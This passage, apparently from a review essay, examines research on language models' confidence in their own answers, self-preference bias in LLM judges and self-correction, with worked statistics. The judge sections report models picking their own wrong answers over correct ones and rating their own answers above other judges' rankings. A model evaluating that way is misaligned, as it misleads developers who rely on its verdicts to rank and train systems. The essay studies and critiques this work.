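A scatter plot in the paper suggests why. The largest differences are in a cluster of wrong answers that models rated near 0 in the user turn and as high as 60% in the assistant turn. A model would rarely choose an answer it rates near 0. The answers it does choose would probably be rated high in either turn, so their ratings have less room to rise. If so, the assistant turn would add little to the rating of a model's own confident answer, such as "Thomas Jefferson", but a lot to the rating of an absurd answer inserted there.

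The questions without options ought to settle this, since a model could write an answer and then judge it in both turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the GSM8K answers "self-generated", but they don't describe sampling any, only replacing the list of options in the prompt with a single answer. That answer could have come from the model being tested or from the answers supplied with each set of questions.

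Without the options, P(True) rose by an average of 7.5 points on MMLU, about half the rise with them. This would make sense if the answers were more plausible to the model, but showing the options could also have affected the ratings in other ways. P(True) rose more on GSM8K, by 19.5 points, so removing the options doesn't consistently shrink the rise.

### Lower ratings and better ratings

With one correct option in four, there is a simple way to look well calibrated. A model that gave every option a rating of 25% would have an ECE of zero, although it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Its Brier score would be

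$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.1875.$$

Anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings toward 25% will therefore tend to improve its calibration on this test. Suppose a model rates every correct option 0.60 and every wrong one 0.50 in the assistant turn, and rates each option 0.15 lower in the user turn. Its ECE falls from 0.475 to 0.40 and its Brier score from 0.23 to 0.17, but it separates right from wrong answers equally well in both turns.

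Most of the models did worse than a constant guess of 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.1875. The average Brier score of P(True) was 0.297 in the assistant turn and 0.208 in the user turn. Only Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.116, and Qwen3 30B, at 0.150, beat the constant guess in the user turn. With stated percentages, none of the six models beat it in either turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC or other direct measure of discrimination. They say the scatter plot shows that the ratings of correct and incorrect answers generally don't form clearly distinct groups. However, the plot pools all the models, and the scores of individual models suggest that a few separate correct from incorrect answers better than that.

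On the verbal scale, moving the answer from the assistant turn to the user turn did more than lower all of Qwen3 4B's ratings by the same amount. Its Brier score fell from 0.476 to 0.060, and an equal reduction in every rating could not have brought it below 0.179. The Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, where an error is a rating minus the outcome (1 or 0). Lowering every rating equally changes only the average error. In the assistant turn, the ECE was 0.545. The average error can't be larger than the ECE, so its square is at most 0.297, which leaves a variance of at least 0.179.

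A score of 0.060 means this model's user-turn ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well. The same calculation rules out a uniform fall for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale and for Llama 3.1 70B on P(True). It doesn't prove that the order of the ratings improved, because a larger fall for low ratings than for high ones could also reduce the variance without changing the order. The researchers would need to report AUROC in both turns to settle that.

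### Showing the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy based on their comparison. After a model has answered, the developer starts a new conversation, puts the question and the answer into the user's message, and asks the model how confident it is in the answer. This requires no retraining and works with models whose parameters are secret.

Averaged over the open models on four-option MMLU, the remedy reduced the ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190. The base versions of the same models had an ECE of 0.096, so this closed about half the gap. On the verbal scale, the remedy reduced the ECE from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base models' 0.340. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't address the causes of overconfidence that lie in training. They also read confidence directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, without asking a model to rate anything. By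 that measure, instruction tuning added 13.1 points to the ECE, and the chat template added only another 2.7.

Whether moving the answer to the user turn helps elsewhere depends on whether a model's ratings are too high or too low. In Voss's tests on Wikipedia tables, three chat models' P(True) was already too low on average. If moving the answers lowered those ratings, as it did on MMLU, calibration would get worse. A developer would first need to check a sample of marked answers, and could use that sample to correct the ratings directly instead.

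Presenting answers in the user turn seems better suited to pooling answers from several sources, because the model's own answer would then get no bonus for appearing in the assistant turn. It would not remove a preference that comes from the content of the answer.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes another option, which is to ask a model for its confidence based on the questions alone and ask for the answers separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. However, it gives every answer to a question the same rating, so it can't help a system choose between two candidates.

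### Hiding and showing a model's first choice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used answers that the models had chosen themselves. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities by choosing "a" or "b". One question asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter, then softened these probabilities with a temperature of 3.3, which they had chosen on other questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible.

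They then built a second prompt, in which the earlier conversation contained either the model's answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also included advice from a fictitious second language model, whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The model could then keep or change its answer.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the adviser's choice was hidden, the model never changed a visible first answer.

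That last condition is the most informative about confidence. The second prompt contains no new evidence about the city, so the model's confidence in its first choice should not change. It changed by no more than 0.001 on average when the first answer was hidden, but ended 0.210 higher when the answer was visible. Selection can't explain the difference, because the model had made the same choice in both conditions.

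These confidence figures are the probabilities of "a" and "b" as a final answer, not judgments of truth, and nobody asked the model whether its first answer was correct. A model might give "b" a high probability only because "My answer is b" appears above and language models tend to repeat recent text.

### Copying, context and attribution

Kumaran and colleagues tested the copying explanation with a much easier task, choosing which of two two-digit numbers is even. In some conversations, they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own visible answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. But this task gives the model very strong evidence for the right answer. A tendency to repeat earlier text could be too weak to outweigh that evidence but strong enough to determine the answer to a hard question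 about latitude.

They also tested whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. They invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so the model had to look up the answer there. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, similar to the earlier results.

The most informative control kept the first answer visible but told the model that another language model "of similar size" had given it. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. A tendency to copy visible answers should have lowered the rate here too. The model favored the visible answer only when told that the answer was its own.

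The comparison isn't perfect because the new message also says that the other model's accuracy is unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight, and it asks whether to change that model's answer instead of "your original answer". The researchers report the rate of changes but not the corresponding confidence figures, so the control doesn't establish how much of the 0.210 rise would disappear.

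This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models treat a visible answer as evidence. An answer from a model of similar size is probably right more than half the time, and Gemma's own first answers were right about three quarters of the time. But seeing the other model's answer made Gemma no more likely to keep it than seeing no answer. Whether a model should give its own answer more weight than another model's depends on what it can infer from having written the answer itself.

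### Other models and the missing baseline

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four more models. They found the same resistance to change in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. Its token probabilities weren't available, so there are no confidence figures for it. DeepSeek 7B didn't respond to advice as the others did, and the researchers didn't analyze it further.

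The table shows how far each model's confidence in its first choice had moved from where it started, when the second prompt contained no advice:

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 | 0.290 |

The gap is largest for GPT-4o, but more than half of it comes from a drop in confidence when the answer was hidden. In that condition, the model is told that its answer "has been replaced by xx" and that it may change it, which could itself cast doubt on the answer. When GPT-4o saw its answer, its confidence rose by 0.136 from its starting level, less than for either Gemma model.

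The comparison between assistant and user turns lacks this baseline. A gap between the two can arise partly because the model rates an answer higher when it is shown as its own, and partly because it rates the answer lower when it is shown as the user's. The proportions differ from model to model. For Gemma 3 12B, nearly all of the gap came from higher ratings of answers shown as its own.

The effect also appears on questions that aren't about latitudes. The researchers converted SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to a four-option format and fitted a statistical model to Gemma's confidence on it. With initial confidence and advice held constant, seeing the first answer added about 1.35 to the log-odds of confidence ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$), enough to raise a confidence of 0.50 to 0.79. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behaviour well on a multiple-choice version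 of GSM8K.

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect choice-supportive bias, psychology's term for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had looked for the same bias in 19 models, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from experiments on people, and also found that models may favour their initial choices. In people, the bias may help to reduce regret or save effort, but neither explanation transfers easily to a network whose input contains the line "My answer is b".

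### When someone disagrees

The same models that raised their confidence on seeing their own answer lost too much of it on hearing a contrary one. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence that a model should have after advice of known accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in "b" and an adviser with 70% accuracy says "a". If "b" is correct, the adviser has a 30% chance of saying "a", and if "b" is wrong, a 70% chance. The model's confidence in "b" should become

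$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

So its confidence should fall by 0.17, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after contrary advice by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. In the example, that would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. After advice that agreed with it, the change was only 1.10 times the correct amount. The ratios for contrary advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

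The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. But a purely sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and these models didn't. Their result also fits Tran's experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) hardly changed after approval but fell sharply when the user proposed a wrong answer.

The two errors can offset each other. When the adviser disagreed and the model was shown its first answer, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was only 0.086 above the Bayesian figure, and GPT-4o's was 0.250 below it. GPT-4o gave up its answer almost as often when the answer was shown (83.8%) as when it was hidden (87.9%).

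## Do models choose their own answer over a better one?

Inflated scores do the most harm when a model chooses between its own answer and another, because a few extra points can then decide which one it picks.

Developers now routinely have strong models compare other models' replies in this way, because human graders are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to rank chatbots and train new ones. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They called a judge's tendency to favor its own replies "self-enhancement bias". Most later papers call it self-preference bias.

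It is hard to test in conversation whether models choose their own answer over a better one, because there is no answer key. If two models each draft a complaint to a landlord, the one acting as judge may prefer its own draft because it is short and blunt, while someone else might prefer the longer, more polite one. Human votes don't settle which is better, because people disagree too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people picked the same winner on MT-Bench only 81% to 82% of the time. A judge that disagrees with the majority may therefore just have less common tastes. Early studies also tested few pairs of models, or gave each judge different rivals, which made judges hard to compare.

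### Questions with a right answer

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues avoided these problems in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with checkable answers. Their 11 judges were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first answered 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 MMLU questions and a set of Python programming tasks (MBPP+). Seven comparison models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, answered the same questions.

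Each judge then saw a question with its own answer and one rival's, labeled only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It replied with a single letter for A, B or a tie. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the two orders produced different winners.

The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. It can't separate bias from merit, so the researchers added two measures that use only the questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. Here is an invented example with 100 such questions:

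| | Judge's own answer is right | Rival's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80 | 20 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 76 | 14 |
| Judge picks the rival's answer | 4 | 6 |

The judge picks its own answer 90 times and is right 76 of those times, so its legitimate self-preference ratio is 76/90, or 84%. In 20 cases its own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. It picks its own in 14 of these, so its harmful self-preference propensity is 14/20, or 70%. Both numbers can be high for the same judge because they have different denominators. Qwen2.5-72B had similar figures on MMLU, 84.1% and 73.5%.

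Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. The legitimate ratio also rose with accuracy, reaching about 97% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

That is probably true, but these correlations are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem. In the example, a judge that always picked its own answer without reading any of them would be right 80% of the time, and its legitimate ratio would also be 80%. Both figures would rise if the model got better at answering questions, even though it still couldn't judge answers. Every comparison in the experiment includes the judge's own answer, so some of the correlation comes from self-preference.

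Harmful propensity doesn't have this problem. On MATH500 and MMLU, it tended to be higher in more accurate models. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 86.2% of the time on MATH500, compared with 29.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The trend was weaker on the programming tasks, where Qwen scored 62.7% and Llama 65.4%.

### How much weight can the 86% bear?

The figure is an average over seven rivals, each counted equally. Against five of them, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, it did so 53.3% and 50.0% of the time. A strong model rarely misses a problem that a weak one solves, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 usable examples for this judge on MATH500.

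One of the perfect scores can't be right as defined. Against Microsoft's Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-72B has a harmful propensity of 100%, meaning that it always picked its own wrong answer over a right one, but also a legitimate ratio of 100%, meaning that it never did. There may have been no cases where Qwen was wrong and Phi-3.5 was right (the repeat experiment reports no result for that pairing), or the researchers may have handled ties differently in the two calculations. Leaving Phi-3.5 out only lowers the average to about 84%, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

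The MMLU result rests on more questions, and it shows that how often a model prefers its own wrong answer depends heavily on which model gave the correct one. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the correct answers of the 1-billion-parameter Llama every time, but rejected GPT-4o's only 20.7% of the time. One explanation is that when a small model is right and a large one is wrong, the small model has often guessed. The judging model compares whole responses, including the explanations, while the researchers score only the final answer, so it could reasonably find its own clear but wrong explanation more convincing than a confused one that ends with the right letter.

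These choices also don't measure how confident the judge is. Chen and colleagues describe stronger models as more confident in their own responses even when wrong, but the models' verdicts are single letters, which are the same whether a judge slightly prefers its own answer or is certain of it.

### Splitting the bias in two

Roytburg and colleagues use the probability behind the letter. They define bias as the average probability of a judge voting for its own answer, minus the share of comparisons its answer deserves to win. That difference splits into two parts:

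$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognized merit}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better. The judge votes for its own answer with average probability $u$ when that answer is worse and $m$ when it is better.

Suppose a judge's answer is better than the other answer in 70% of comparisons, and the judge votes for its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. The judge then votes for its own worse answer in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all comparisons (unearned credit) and against its own better answer in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% (unrecognized merit). The bias is the difference, 11 percentage points. It also equals the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for itself, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%, minus the 70% in which its answer is better.

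The split shows that a judge can give itself a lot of unearned credit without it showing in the total, if it also fails to recognize its good answers. It also shows why neither the total nor $u$ alone measures favoritism. A judge that tosses a coin has no preference, and its $u = m = 0.5$. With the same 70% share of better answers, its bias is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, so it appears to be prejudiced against its own work. Judged by $u$ alone, it appears to favor itself, because it picks its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse.

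Coin-tossing is not a far-fetched possibility, because these are questions that the judge has already got wrong.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues allow for such guessing with an outcome-matched control, in which another model's wrong answer stands in for the judge's own. If a judge answered "James Monroe" to the question about the third president, and a rival correctly answered "Thomas Jefferson", the stand-in comes from a third model that also got the question wrong. If $s_J(A, R)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $A$ over the rival's answer $R$, the measure is the average over $N$ examples of

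$$s_J(\text{own wrong answer}, R) - s_J(\text{stand-in's wrong answer}, R).$$

When several models got the question wrong, the researchers average the judge's votes for all of them.

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The others used open-ended requests, news summaries, and reading questions with reworded answers. Some of these tasks have no answer key, so other language models decided which answer was worse. The published results give the vote for the judge's own answer and its difference from the vote for the stand-ins, so the stand-in vote can be found by subtraction.

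| Judge and questions | Examples | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for stand-in's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 45 | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
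| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The control changes which judges look biased. On AlpacaEval, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose its own answer over a better one most often (49.8%), and the 32-billion version did so least often (22.3%). The small model did this because it could not tell good answers from bad ones, and after the control its excess was −0.2 points. The large model's excess was 11.9 points, the second highest of eight.

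But the finding about stronger models remains after the control. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the 72-billion one. The pattern was more erratic on MATH500 and MBPP+, although the largest model again had the largest excess.

### Is a stand-in's mistake as good as the judge's own?

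The control matches answers by whether they are correct, but two wrong answers can differ greatly in plausibility. A model tends to make the mistakes it finds most convincing, which is the selection effect described earlier. It could therefore vote for its own "Monroe" more often than for another model's "Madison" without favoring the answer because it is its own. So even the excess that remains after the control is an upper limit on favoritism in this stricter sense, at least if the stand-ins are otherwise comparable.

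An appendix tests whether a preference for particular wrong answers explains the excess. The researchers kept only stand-ins that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the two responses differed only in reasoning and wording. Averaged over the three sets of questions with answer keys, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, Qwen2.5-32B's barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.8, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Standard errors were between 1.7 and 2.5 points. A preference for particular wrong answers therefore can't fully explain the excess for these three judges. They also preferred their own way of arguing for the answer, or something else about the text.

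For several smaller judges, the excess was close to zero or negative with either kind of stand-in.

Stand-ins can also be too good. For GPT-4, the researchers took them from three newer models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. GPT-4 gave these models' summaries 70% of its votes, even though GPT-5, the referee, had rated them worse than the reference summaries. Either GPT-4 and GPT-5 have different preferences or GPT-4 is a poor judge of summaries. The −22.8 in the table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 underrates its own work.

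The researchers also use entropy to argue that uncertainty, not self-preference, drives most of the votes. A vote's entropy is highest when the judge is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Average entropy in comparisons that included the judge's own answer had a correlation of 0.85 with average entropy in those with a stand-in. This is weak evidence about favoritism, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favors. A judge that votes for the stand-in with probability 0.4 and for its own answer with probability 0.6 has the same entropy in both comparisons, despite shifting 20 percentage points in its own favor.

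### What the 89.6% measures

Roytburg and colleagues describe their summary figure of 89.6% differently in their abstract and introduction. In the abstract, they write that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as though the surviving findings contain most of the bias. In the introduction, they attribute the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty, which would make it the part that does not survive.

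The results support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and task that exclude the news summaries, the control lowers the vote for the judge's own worse answer by an average of 89.55%. The conclusion gives the remainder as 10.4%. The 51% seems to be the share of combinations that still show a significant excess, which is 28 of 54 when the news summaries are included.

The 89.6% is an average of relative changes that vary widely, so it doesn't show that each judge has a tenth of the bias that earlier studies reported. Llama 3.2 3B's change of −167% on MMLU raises the average reduction, while Gemma 2 9B's figure on AlpacaEval fell by less than half. The original figures also overstate bias, because they count every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference. A judge that chose at random would start at 50%, and the control would remove all of it.

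Over the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answers about 5 percentage points more often than for the stand-ins' worse answers. The difference ranged from 13 points less often to 23 points more often.

### Is reasoning a remedy?

Like a model giving P(True), a judge that answers with one letter can't work through the problem first. Chen and colleagues therefore let five of their judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, typically in 100 to 240 tokens for a mathematics problem. They also tested five models that DeepSeek had built from the same Llama and Qwen families and trained to write much longer reasoning, roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens per mathematics problem.

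Roytburg and colleagues repeated the shorter version with their control. The table shows averages across the five judges in each study. The harmful propensity is a percentage of cases, and the excess over stand-ins is in percentage points.

| Questions | Harmful propensity: no reasoning | Harmful propensity: short | Harmful propensity: long | Excess over stand-ins: no reasoning | Excess over stand-ins: short |
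|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Without the control, reasoning helps on every set of questions. It helps most on code, where a judge can trace what a function does, and least on MMLU, perhaps because many of those questions test recall.

The fall from 52% to 11% on code with long reasoning can't be credited only to the reasoning before the verdict, though. The DeepSeek models also used long reasoning to produce the answers they judged, so the judge, the answers and the set of missed questions all changed at once. The earlier results are easier to interpret because the same model judged with and without short reasoning.

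Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence for short reasoning inconsistent, and say that self-preference on MMLU went up overall. The increase is in the raw votes, which rose for four of the five judges, but the controlled figures fell for all five. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and question set. The main exception was mathematics, where it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

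Their tables are therefore more favorable to reasoning than their text, but the two runs are hard to compare. The run with reasoning used far more examples, for instance 887 instead of 145 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and the additional questions may differ in difficulty.

Reasoning could lower the harmful propensity by making a judge better at spotting wrong answers from any source, or by reducing the extra credit it gives its own answers. The control separates these effects, but Roytburg and colleagues applied it only to short reasoning, so the much larger improvement from long reasoning might be entirely due to better judgment. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the judge still overrates its own answers, but not to a developer who only wants fewer wrong verdicts.

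### Eight judges and no answer key

Most of the judge models discussed so far date from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones on questions that practicing American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered all 620 questions. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the models' names removed and the answers in random order.

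The main measure is the average place the seven other judges gave an answer minus the place its own model gave it. On average, all eight models placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, with a mean gap of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate against the other answers implies that it placed its own at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7.

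Comparing judges' ratings of the same answer keeps a model from looking biased just because its answers are good. Using ranks instead of scores also accounts for some judges being stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it graded every model harshly.

The researchers found no link between bias and answer quality, which they take as a sign that self-preference is a property of the individual judge. But their measure limits how much bias a model can show when other judges rank its answers highly. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about 2.0 on average, so its bias couldn't have been much more than 1.0, and it measured 0.97. Opus put its own answer above 99.4% of the others, but this measure can't show whether it is as partial as GPT-5.6 Sol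 or is right about its answers.

As in the selection example, disagreement alone can't show which judge is mistaken, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that blinded review by physicians "remains incomplete".

The design still shows that the judges can't all have placed their own answers correctly. The places in a ranking of eight average 4.5, so if all eight judges had done so, those placements would also average 4.5. The published win rates imply an average of about 3.4, so on average the judges placed their own answers about one place too high. This assumes the answers have one correct ranking. If two good physicians could reasonably prefer different answers, part of the gap is a difference in taste.

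The scoring criteria don't explain the bias. Removing all five, which might have rewarded a certain style, left the average at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The order in which the answers were presented made no difference either. The judges favored their own answers even without being told who had written each one, and telling them reduced the bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on 200 questions. When the same models conducted and ranked simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

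Judges generally preferred longer answers, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. This shared preference alone can't explain why a model ranks its own answer higher than other judges do, since they all see the same text. But the pattern would appear if models differed in how much they value length and each wrote answers of the length it prefers.

### Models that favor other models' answers

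Yang and colleagues found that many models are biased against their own answers. They tested 20 models on 100 requests from AlpacaEval and looked only at pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

The researchers measured how often each model picked its own answer over an equally good one, regardless of which came first. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same model picked a designated answer from pairs of equally good answers written entirely by others. A model that chooses by position or at random should have about the same rate in both cases, so the difference should be near zero.

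| Judge | Picked own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three scored too close to zero to tell. The size of the difference is hard to compare across models. For example, DeepSeek-R1 rarely chose the same answer when the order changed, so its baseline was only 10.5%, and it could not have scored much lower than −9.7.

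The negative results depend on the paired answers being equally good. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. When scores are this noisy, a 9 is more likely to be too high for a weak model's answer than for a strong model's, so a fair judge would often prefer the strong model's answer. That would make weak models appear to disfavor themselves and strong models appear to favor themselves. This might explain some of the negative results for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, but it is unlikely to explain those for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

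Human grading also gives some support to the automatic method. Three people grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, mostly ones with close scores, and their groupings agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs.

Llama 3.3 70B also appears in the stand-in experiment, where it voted for its own wrong MMLU answers 23.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. On everyday requests, it picked its own equally good answers 15.1 points less often than the baseline. The two methods differ in more than the questions, so the change of sign may not reflect a change in the model's behavior. Even so, a developer who measured this judge's bias on exam questions and subtracted that amount from its votes on everyday requests could easily make its verdicts worse.

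## Why do models miss errors in their own answers?

A model that names James Monroe as the third US president and doesn't correct itself may not know that the answer is Thomas Jefferson, in which case it would miss the error no matter who made it. Or it may know this, and would correct a user who named Monroe, but fail to apply that knowledge to its own answer. Only the second case is a bias toward its own output. Both lead to the same uncorrected error, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting how often models correct themselves.

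### Early work on self-correction

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested these claims on models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Each model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer for problems and answering again with access to the review.

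Some of the earlier experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two rounds, no key |
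|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains with the key are weak evidence that the models recognized their errors. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program guessed at random among the other four whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong, with up to two tries per question and the key to check each guess, it would raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%.

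Without the answer key, the models got worse, but this isn't evidence that they overrated their own answers, because a model that did so would keep them. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct GSM8K answer to a wrong one than the reverse, and Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same problems. The request to "report any serious problems you find" may have suggested that there were problems to find. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. The models' tendency to abandon correct answers resembles Gemma's overreaction to contrary advice in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues.

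Huang and colleagues conclude that models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. This suggests that models miss their own errors because they don't know enough to spot them, but the researchers didn't test whether the models judged other people's reasoning any better.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find an error and whether they can fix it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. The researchers then asked five models to identify the first wrong step or say that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, answering 52.9% correctly when it checked each step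 separately.

Four of the five models were checking another model's work, so favoritism toward their own answers can't explain their failures. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, got about 24% right, worse than GPT-4 but better than GPT-3.5, which got about 15%. Tyen and colleagues warn against reading much into PaLM 2's score, because they selected the solutions according to whether PaLM 2 had reached the right answer.

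To test correction, Tyen and colleagues cut off each of PaLM 2's solutions just before the first wrong step and had the model rewrite that step, with up to eight attempts to get a different one. On the shuffled-objects task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong final answers, compared with 20.4% when the program restarted from a random step. They infer that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But here the program rejected the old step, so the result shows only that PaLM 2 could often write a better one, and more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

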